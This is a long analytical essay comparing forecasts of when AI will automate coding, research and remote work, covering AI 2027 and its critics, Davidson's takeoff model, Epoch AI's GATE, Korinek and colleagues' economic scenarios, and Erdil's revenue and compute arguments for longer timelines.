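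The first method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The second gave Lifland 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. After accounting for factors outside the models, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028, while three FutureSearch forecasters arrived at 2033. The scenario's date was therefore at the early end of the forecasts in its supporting research. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

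In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in computational physics, published a long critique of these models that mainly criticized the shape of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities of 45 and 40 percent, respectively, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Such a curve becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon is infinite by December 2028.

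On the superexponential curve, the starting point hardly matters. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months on an ordinary exponential, ending in 2031, and 37 months on the superexponential curve, ending in the spring of 2028 (both before the forecast's other adjustments). If the best model of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, making it sixty times worse, the exponential date would slip by more than two years but the superexponential date by less than four months. The forecast therefore depends much more on the choice of curve than on how capable today's AI is. Titotal argued that neither the few data points nor the reasons given could justify such a consequential choice, and that other curves fitted the same points but led to very different dates.

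Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons did not come from the model. AI 2027 now includes a replacement graph and a note that the team made a mistake in generating the original curve.

Lifland replied publicly, accepting several of the errors but standing by the superexponential option. He and his colleagues defend it partly on the conceptual ground that they expect AI to one day beat people at coding tasks of any length. An exponential trend gives only a finite horizon at any date, so they argue that the real trend must eventually become superexponential. They add that, for humans at least, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller leap than going from one-day to two-day projects.

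I think titotal has the stronger argument. No forecaster disputes that the trend could bend, but "eventually" doesn't specify whether it bends in 2025 or 2035, or whether it bends by 10 percent per doubling.

Kokotajlo concedes that a sudden jump at some unknown date would fit the argument as well as a smooth curve. The choice of curve still matters a great deal. When he switched to a plain exponential in the team's newer model in December 2025 and kept his other settings the same, the forecast for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034.

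In May 2025, before the critique, Lifland moved his two model medians to 2029 and 2030. The team later found a bug in the code that estimated how much AIs short of the superhuman coder speed up research. In one example, an AI halfway to that level should have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.87, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. Since December 2025, both supplements have carried a disclaimer that they rely "substantially on intuitive judgment".

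### One model in place of two

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced both supplements with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The supplements used separate simulations, one ending at the superhuman coder and the other starting there. The new model uses the same equations from the present day to superintelligence. In this model, better coding lets a company run experiments faster, better research taste makes each experiment worth more, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run.

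The team divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Unlike the superhuman coder, it doesn't have to be 30 times faster than the staff, so the dates for the two are not directly comparable. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human's research taste and can take over research completely. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

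The remote worker appears in that last stage, under the name "top-human-expert-dominating AI". The team counts a system as reaching it if the system could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare. That is much more support than a new hire gets. The ladder also places the automation of remote work after that of AI research, although the team says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

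These milestones depend less than their names suggest on whole workers arriving all at once. An AI counts as an automated coder if a company with the AI and no human coders would go as fast as the same company with human coders and no AI. In the model, AI speeds up research long before it passes this test, and the equations have no sudden jump when it does.

On Lifland's settings, the old time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 with a superexponential trend, or September 2028 with an exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031, which is where the "3 to 5 years" later comes from. The team accounts for the five-year difference roughly as follows:

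| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Counting the chips that experiments need | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The largest item is partly the bug and partly a conceptual mistake. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work. The old model left this out and assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast.

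The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about the technology did. Very little of the delay in its forecast came from disappointing AI progress. That is to its credit, but readers have reason to be wary of any single date from a forecast that can move by up to five years while the world stays much the same.

Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take little more than three times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, and the explosion dies out unless more chips arrive. But in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model.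 Lifland, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, gave a 30 percent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three years.

### The forecasts against events in 2026

A scenario with dates and numbers can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, the takeoff they had imagined for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in chips and staff slowed. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75 percent.

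They marked down their chapter on China, in which Beijing merges its AI companies' research by mid-2026. They also marked down a prediction about how much the public would care about AI, and they call it their biggest error.

A pace of 75 percent is respectable, but it applies to the easier half of the paper. AI 2027 extrapolates existing trends up to the end of 2026 and describes everything after that as much less grounded. Good predictions about those trends can't confirm that a superhuman researcher would multiply progress by 25.

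In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The two still disagree partly over the forecasting model's settings. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks an automated coder needs only a time horizon long enough for it to start improving faster than its tasks lengthen. The AI Futures Project guesses that their biggest difference outside the model is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents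 is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) addressed the weakness titotal had criticized. They conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

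Kokotajlo's version assumes that uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. This estimate is much less sensitive to the shape of the curve. Even if uplift today were only 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated it, the same doubling time would give an automated coder in 2030.

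The doubling time is less certain. It relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months already allows for some of this, since the surveys alone imply a shorter doubling time.

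Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging. But they had chosen the inputs by judgment, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards confirming their existing beliefs. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. Starting with this update, the AI Futures Project also made all its forecasts on the condition that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

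The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. This implies that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which they reckoned was five months ahead of the scenario they had been marking as slow.

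Their surprise makes sense, because in August Kokotajlo thought AI was doubling the speed of coding, and by the team's account of research, faster coding speeds up overall progress much less. If METR is right, AI is already helping with far more than writing code, and the feedback loop that the ladder depends on has started.

But METR's figure is an estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, too small to be much of an explosion. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. Their earlier errors mostly made AI's effect on research look too large too soon, and this forecast also depends on that effect.

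## The case for tracking the share of tasks automated

If METR's estimate is right, AI made research at one company about 1.7 times faster before anyone had built an automated coder. Forecasters who track the share of tasks that AI can do would have expected this kind of early speedup. In their models, AI takes over work one task at a time, and each new task speeds up progress a little. The point when AI could replace a whole worker has no special importance in the models.

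Tom Davidson built the best-known of these models in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, and his median estimate is about three years. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year, including any engineering and reorganising, if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

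Davidson defines a cognitive task as anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain. Diagnosing a leaking pipe by looking at it therefore counts, even though a plumber can't work from home. The share of tasks automated includes tasks done by separate AIs. If one program matched the accountant's payments and another drafted her Friday page, both would add to the share.

Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. AI might pass 5 percent through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labor, so AI that could do 20 percent of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

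### How the share of tasks feeds back on itself

In Davidson's model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Effective compute is the dollars spent on the run, multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI learns more tasks, including some in chip design and algorithms research. This speeds up research, so chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The economy also grows faster, which leaves more money for the next training run. That run is larger than human effort alone would have made it, so AI learns still more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks and raise their spending much faster from then on.

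How long takeoff lasts depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than to train AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he finds 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough to close the gap, or about 5 OOMs. Among humans, a brain 10 percent larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, and extrapolating that relationship to a brain ten times larger suggests only 2 OOMs.

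In the model, covering the 4 OOMs would take about 12 years if nobody used AI to improve AI, but takes about 5 with that feedback. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median fell to 2.9 years, partly because some simulations assumed that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. One simulation in ten gave less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gave more than 12.5. After allowing for what the model leaves out, he kept a median of 3 years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

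Some of Davidson's inputs now look slow. In his rough calculation, effective compute grows by about half an OOM a year without help from AI. *Situational Awareness* estimates tenfold annual growth, at which 4 OOMs would take four years even if AI contributed nothing. Davidson's main simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, but when he lowered the compute needed for AGI by 5 OOMs, the median moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

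A more serious gap is that the model omits training data and practice environments. If developers have to build practice material for one kind of office work at a time, effective compute could keep growing while the share of tasks automated barely rises.

In Davidson's model, a shorter takeoff delays AGI if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he shortens takeoff by two years, and AGI arrives three years later than it otherwise would. A short takeoff means that AI can do little until it can do nearly everything, so researchers get less help from it along the way. If a drop-in worker appeared with few useful systems before it, humans would have had to do most of the work of inventing it.

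These dates are for when AI could do the work. Davidson expects companies to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent, but he expects much less delay in AI research.

### GATE and the 23 percent year

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put Davidson's model online, so anyone can replace his inputs with their own. Epoch AI then built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), which has more economics in it. Davidson chose the growth rates of investment by judgment, while in *GATE* an imaginary planner sets investment to give people the most consumption over time.

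GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into a stock of effective compute. The automation module turns that stock into automated work. The macroeconomic module combines AI labor, human labor and other capital into output, which the planner divides between consumption and investment, including in AI.

The planner can use effective compute to train more capable AI, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do, or to run more copies of the AI it has, which raises the number of "digital workers" available for each of those tasks. The share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100 percent.

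Users can change how much compute full automation requires, how well AI makes up for missing human work, the returns to research, the maximum efficiency of chips, and how hard it is to build new capacity quickly. They can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labor force for good. Optional add-ons make investors unsure how much compute automation needs, or make them undervalue research that benefits others.

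GATE's default run projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027. On their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast at around one in a thousand. With 2027 a few weeks away, their scepticism looks sound. The projection is too high partly because the default run assumes a planner who knows exactly what AI investment will bring and can start spending at once. Epoch AI itself expects uncertainty to hold investment down.

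Benzell and Fradkin are more critical of the automation module. They like that it separates training from running, but they see no particular justification for the S-shaped curve and can't tell where Epoch AI got its assumption that machines already do 10 percent of tasks. The criticism matters because the model's results depend mostly on this curve, which sets how many tasks a given amount of compute will automate. If the curve is a guess, modeling chips and savings carefully won't make the results reliable.

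Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE does not model the supply of data, reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, and uses a fixed list of tasks. GATE also leaves out all productivity gains that don't come from AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) skip the curve in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They take the path of AI as given and work out how it would affect the US economy by the start of 2030, without attaching probabilities to their scenarios.

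They also distinguish automatable work from automated work. One input is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and another is how much of that work people actually use AI for. Multiplying the two gives the share of all work done with AI, which includes both automation and help for workers who still do the task. Automation makes up half of this share in the modest scenario, three quarters in the substantial one and nine tenths in the extreme one.

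| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
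| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI makes people or machines 57 percent more productive at the work they do with it (0.45 on a logarithmic scale). Labor earns 60 percent of income, so economy-wide productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 percent. GDP rises by more because businesses also buy more equipment, including chips, to do the automated work.

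Unemployment rises because people who lose office work can't quickly become electricians. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, and everyone else earns 34 percent more, because office work is now plentiful and the economy needs more of everything else. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, even though the model doesn't require an AI that could do all of any one of their jobs.

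Even the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues is a little slower than Davidson's median. They estimate that AI affected about 22 percent of cognitive work at their mid-2026 starting point, which is close to the share at which Davidson starts measuring. In their extreme scenario, AI reaches 80 percent by 2030, while Davidson's median of three years, counted from mid-2026, would bring it to 100 percent in 2029. The comparison is loose because the 22 percent comes from records of which tasks people use Claude for at work, and using AI for a task is weaker evidence of automation than being able to hand the task over. The Anthropic Institute published the paper.

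The paper's model can't show whether a takeoff is coming, because it leaves out the feedback loop central to Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Research funding rises as the economy grows, but the research doesn't make AI any better at automating tasks. In the extreme scenario, the extra funding adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound. Anyone using the model has to include any speed-up from AI improving itself in the inputs.

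### Why so much depends on the last few percent

The limits on the accountant's speed follow a general formula. If AI does a share *a* of a job instantly, the job gets done 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, so automating 50 percent of it only doubles the speed.

It assumes that nothing can substitute for the remaining work, and that people move to that work when AI takes over their other tasks. If they left the labor force instead, the remaining work would go no faster than before and output wouldn't rise.

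Economists relax the first assumption with a constant-elasticity production function. In a version with only two groups of tasks, it is

*Y* = [*a* × *A*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *H*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Y* is total output, *A* is the output of each automated task, and *H* is the output of each remaining task, all as multiples of their levels before automation. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, *H* is 1/(1 − *a*). The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another, and the function gives the strict result above. Substitution gets easier as σ rises. For example, if matching payments cost nothing, the accountant's company could match them every hour, catch odd bills while people still remembered them, and need fewer phone calls.

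With unlimited AI output and σ below 1, the function simplifies to 1/(1 − *a*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which squares the strict result of 1/(1 − *a*). Davidson's best guess is equivalent to about 0.67, which cubes it, so automating half of all tasks could multiply output by as much as 8 instead of 2.

AI output won't be unlimited, though. The next table assumes that AI does a thousand times as much of each automated task as people used to, so full automation multiplies output by a thousand regardless of the elasticity.

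| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 (strict) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 7.3 | 45 |
| 90% | 10 | 92 | 277 | 631 |
| 99% | 100 | 917 | 958 | 977 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The gains from automation arrive earlier when tasks are easier to substitute for one another. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, more than 60 percent of the eventual gain has arrived by the time AI does 90 percent of tasks, compared with about 1 percent under strict bottlenecks. At the elasticities that Davidson and Korinek et al. use, most of the gain still comes from automating the last 10 percent of tasks.

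A model without a worker milestone can therefore still produce a jump in output that looks much like the arrival of an automated remote worker. If the share of tasks automated rose steadily from 20 to 100 percent over Davidson's 2.9 years, the last 10 percentage points would take a little over four months. Under strict bottlenecks, output would rise from 10 times its old level to 1,000 times in those four months. An employer who had watched AI improve smoothly for years would experience this as Aschenbrenner's sonic boom. With an elasticity of 1, output would rise by less than 60 percent over the same period, after an enormous earlier increase.

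Whether automation feels gradual thus depends more on the elasticity, which nobody knows well, than on whether a forecaster counts tasks or workers. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, according to Korinek and colleagues, and mostly come from comparing broad groups of occupations. None is based on an economy where one kind of work has become a thousand times more plentiful.

The same arithmetic applies to Karnofsky's worry about AI that can automate only 99 percent of research. Davidson writes that he used to give this kind of objection more weight, but now thinks that AI able to do 90 percent of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the remaining 10 percent would soon be automated too. Even under strict bottlenecks, research at 90 percent automation goes ten times as fast, so a problem that would have taken ten years takes one. This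 argument works if research can solve the remaining tasks, but it is weaker if they involve waiting for a large experiment to finish or for a regulator.

Some of the remaining tasks may not matter for growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't require. He suggests that energy, logistics and science are bottleneck work, while hospitality, crafts and customer support are supplementary. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power does, even if humans keep some supplementary jobs forever.

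On this view, whether an economy takes off depends on which tasks are left to automate, so it might take off with 95 percent of its tasks automated or fail to take off with 99 percent. A function that gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity can't represent this difference. Restrepo's result describes where an economy ends up, but not how many years it takes to get there.

### Whether a job is a list of tasks

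All these models assume that someone could write out the accountant's week as a list of tasks. The list would include matching payments and drafting the Friday page, but probably not remembering last spring's double bill. Someone also has to give the AI each piece of work, notice when two pieces don't match, and decide which problem to work on first. An AI that could do 90 percent of the listed tasks might therefore leave the accountant with much more than 10 percent of her job.

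Fradkin gives a related example from the podcast he and Benzell record. Software now writes the transcript with very little help, so that task counts as automated. But without the software they probably wouldn't have had a transcript, so it has hardly saved them any work. He argues that to understand the effects of partial automation, we must first think hard about what a task is and what a job is. Benzell adds that GATE needs a single elasticity to cover every pair of tasks in the economy, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus, and he has no idea how anyone would estimate it.

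Tasks are easily confused with jobs. Davidson's forecast was about tasks, but Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes it in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* as three years from AIs that can do 20 percent of all human jobs to AIs that can do 100 percent.

Epoch AI concedes that tasks may depend on one another in complicated ways, and says it kept GATE's list simple to keep the model simple. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge a growing body of research that treats occupations as bundles of tasks, but they leave it out. In some of that research, the effect on a worker depends on which tasks are automated. If AI took over the accountant's routine matching, her remaining work would require more expertise and might pay better, whereas she might earn less if it took over her judgment about odd bills.

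Davidson has a better answer. His definition already gives companies a year to reorganise, so a task that AI can do only after a complete redesign of the job doesn't count towards the share. And if jobs are hard to split up, AI won't be able to readily automate even 20 percent of tasks until it is nearly good enough to do whole jobs. That narrows the gap between 20 and 100 percent and makes takeoff faster, which is one of his reasons for not choosing a gap larger than 4 orders of magnitude.

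The answer leaves the model intact but concedes much of Aschenbrenner's claim. The harder it is to separate a job's tasks, the more the share automated will stay low for years and then rise sharply, which is how a drop-in worker would appear in Davidson's figures. Davidson doesn't say how much this should shrink the gap, and nobody has measured it. One sign would be whether companies can reorganise office jobs around the tasks AI can do while its share of those jobs' tasks is still modest. If they can, as they have begun to in programming, the gradual models will have described the period well. If they mostly can't, a low share will offer little reassurance that a sharp rise isn't coming.

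## The case that automating remote work will take longer and matter most outside AI labs

Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to automate office work in waves over years or decades, and they think most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs. They developed this view as researchers at Epoch AI. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company intended to help automate this work.

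This is the view of the three founders, not of Epoch AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) noted that many of his colleagues had much shorter timelines than his. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave a 30 percent chance of it happening within 10. The founders also disagree among themselves. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that Barnett thought full automation could take 10 to 20 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu thought it might take 20 to 30.

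### Skills that benchmarks miss

Erdil argues that no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work. Forecasters with short timelines often reason that AI has improved enormously in five years and has little further to go. Erdil's objection is that they are extrapolating how impressive the models seem, and nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can replace an accountant.

In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, the 2023 debate, Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30. He said AI's reasoning and revenue had grown faster than he expected, but he didn't cut the median further because AI's agency, executive function and ability to stay coherent over a long context had stayed roughly on trend. Better reasoning helps with matching the accountant's payments, but an AI would need the slower-improving abilities to notice on Tuesday that a message has gone unanswered, and to remember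 on Friday why it split Wednesday's bill.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, listed similar weaknesses and proposed fixing them with better training data. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. The internet supplied enough writing to teach models language, but not to make them reliable workers. Mechanize's founders think models will have to learn from data on professionals at work and then practise in simulated workplaces that score them automatically.

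In 2025 those simulations were crude. Most didn't let a model work with more than two others at once, and a common tool for connecting models to Slack couldn't search messages. Scoring is also hard when a customer hasn't specified exactly what she wants, or when a shortcut in today's code will cause trouble a year later.

For these reasons, the founders expect software engineering to be one of the first office jobs that AI transforms and one of the last that it takes over completely. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, yet programmers still have jobs. As AI writes more of the remaining code, engineers can spend their time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. The founders think only a "drop-in remote worker" could do all of that too, and they expect one to come after AI has taken over a large share of other office work.

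Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI companies, so its founders have a commercial reason to think that data is the bottleneck. But Erdil was arguing for long timelines before the company existed, and its daily work provides some evidence. According to *What working at Mechanize is like*, a recruitment page archived on gwern.net, the company's engineers write little code themselves because "humans writing code is too slow", and new hires most often go wrong by underestimating the agents. The page advises them to make their first idea for a task ten times harder. The company likes to find cases where an agent settles an important design question alone when it should have asked someone. The accountant's replacement would make the same kind of mistake by guessing what an unmatched payment was for instead of calling the sales manager.

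Forecasters with short timelines can reply that AI will help remove the data bottleneck. Mechanize says it already uses AI for part of the work of creating its tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which is about software engineering, predicts faster AI progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because more useful models speed up AI research.

The qualification "easy-to-verify" still allows for Erdil's objection. Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time making sure the automatic scoring is fair, which suggests that judging work remains difficult even in programming. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* names four main questions that AGI forecasters have yet to settle, and one of them is how much worse AI does at messy work than at clean work.

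### Erdil's revenue test

Erdil chose Nvidia's revenue as a trend that tracked AI's effect on the economy. The company reports this figure every quarter, and it includes sales to large technology companies as well as AI labs. He then estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. Labor earns about 60 percent of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

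If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 annualized revenue had grown in roughly a straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil considered the straight line too pessimistic and preferred a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent every time revenue doubles.

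He cites the internet boom as a precedent for a slowdown. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After adjusting for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $385 billion. At the same percentage growth, the time to $20 trillion is

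ln(20,000 ÷ 385) ÷ ln(2.06) = 3.95 ÷ 0.723 ≈ 5.5 years,

which ends around the beginning of 2032. Erdil's own calculation pointed to 2032 or 2033, so the date has moved slightly earlier. The straight line has broken, because annualized revenue rose by almost $50 billion a quarter over the year instead of $20 billion.

Forecasters with short timelines prefer a different series. Lifland and colleagues use the leading AI developer's revenue instead of Nvidia's. They estimate that it is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has been growing about tenfold. They use revenue to predict when the automated coder will arrive, not when all remote work will be automated, but their growth rates can also be used in Erdil's test. The table's last column starts from Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion in November 2026.

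| Time until revenue reaches $20 trillion a year | Nvidia, from April 2025 (Erdil) | Nvidia, from July 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth | 7 to 8 years | 5.5 years | About 3 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | Decades | 18 years | 16 to 19 years |
| Same dollar growth | Centuries | 100 years | 320 years |

Switching from Nvidia to Anthropic takes a couple of years off the forecast if growth continues at the same rate, and makes little difference if growth slows as Erdil expects. The assumption about the slowdown matters far more. On the 2026 numbers, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in seven and a half years if its growth rate fell by 10 percent per doubling. On those numbers, Erdil is wrong to say that the exact figure of 30 percent isn't essential because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines.

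Nvidia's revenue growth did not slow in its latest year. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and Nvidia's revenue has now doubled in one of those years. This is only weak evidence against him, since the internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times before its growth slowed.

The $20 trillion threshold is also uncertain because it is based on AI earning as much as the people it replaces, and competition could push the price of AI's work much lower. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of current wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue would pass it in a little over two years at its recent growth rate. But that revenue measures what companies spend on chips, and they could buy far too many in the hope of automation that doesn't come.

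### The computing power that remote work might need

Erdil also uses the supply of computing power to argue for a 20-year timeline. He expects the first AIs that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the human brain to do the same work. His reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily do things people find hard, such as long division, but struggle with things people do effortlessly. Brains faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at arithmetic, so computers outperform them at it by a factor of billions. By Erdil's estimates, computers are about 1,000 times faster than people at translation, but less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks better suited to brains.

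He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to about 4 million brains. If chips keep improving at the current pace for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would then buy 10^26 operations a second, about ten times as many as all human brains perform together.

Comparing AI chips with all human brains overstates the computing power that remote work requires. Matching every brain around the clock would take 2,500 times as many Nvidia chips as there were in late 2024. If one person in ten works remotely, for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, matching only those hours would take about 60 times as many.

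Someone with short timelines could reply that AI is quickly getting cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Those measurements cover mathematics, science and games of skill, the narrow tasks that Erdil thinks mislead people. He can also point out that each new kind of agent has needed more computation than the last. But an ability that is expensive at first can still become cheap quickly. If the cost of automated office work also fell thirteenfold a year, an AI that first did the accountant's job for 100 times her salary would match her salary in less than two years.

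Erdil's better evidence is AI revenue. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. He estimated that this figure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, although models had improved greatly. Companies had increased their revenue by running more chips, and he expected this pattern to continue until AI had automated much of the economy.

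### Ordinary jobs or research

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Erdil and Barnett that Epoch AI published in March 2025, disputes the view of many AI executives that AI will change the world mainly through scientific research. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research and development (R&D). About half of the growth came from workers having more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so an AI that could do both kinds of work would earn most of its money outside research.

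A forecaster with short timelines can accept all of this, because automated researchers could speed up AI progress while adding almost nothing to GDP. Erdil and Barnett need two further claims to show that the takeoff won't start inside an AI company. One is that automated AI research would soon run short of computing power for experiments. The other is that AI won't be able to do a researcher's whole job until it can do most other jobs.

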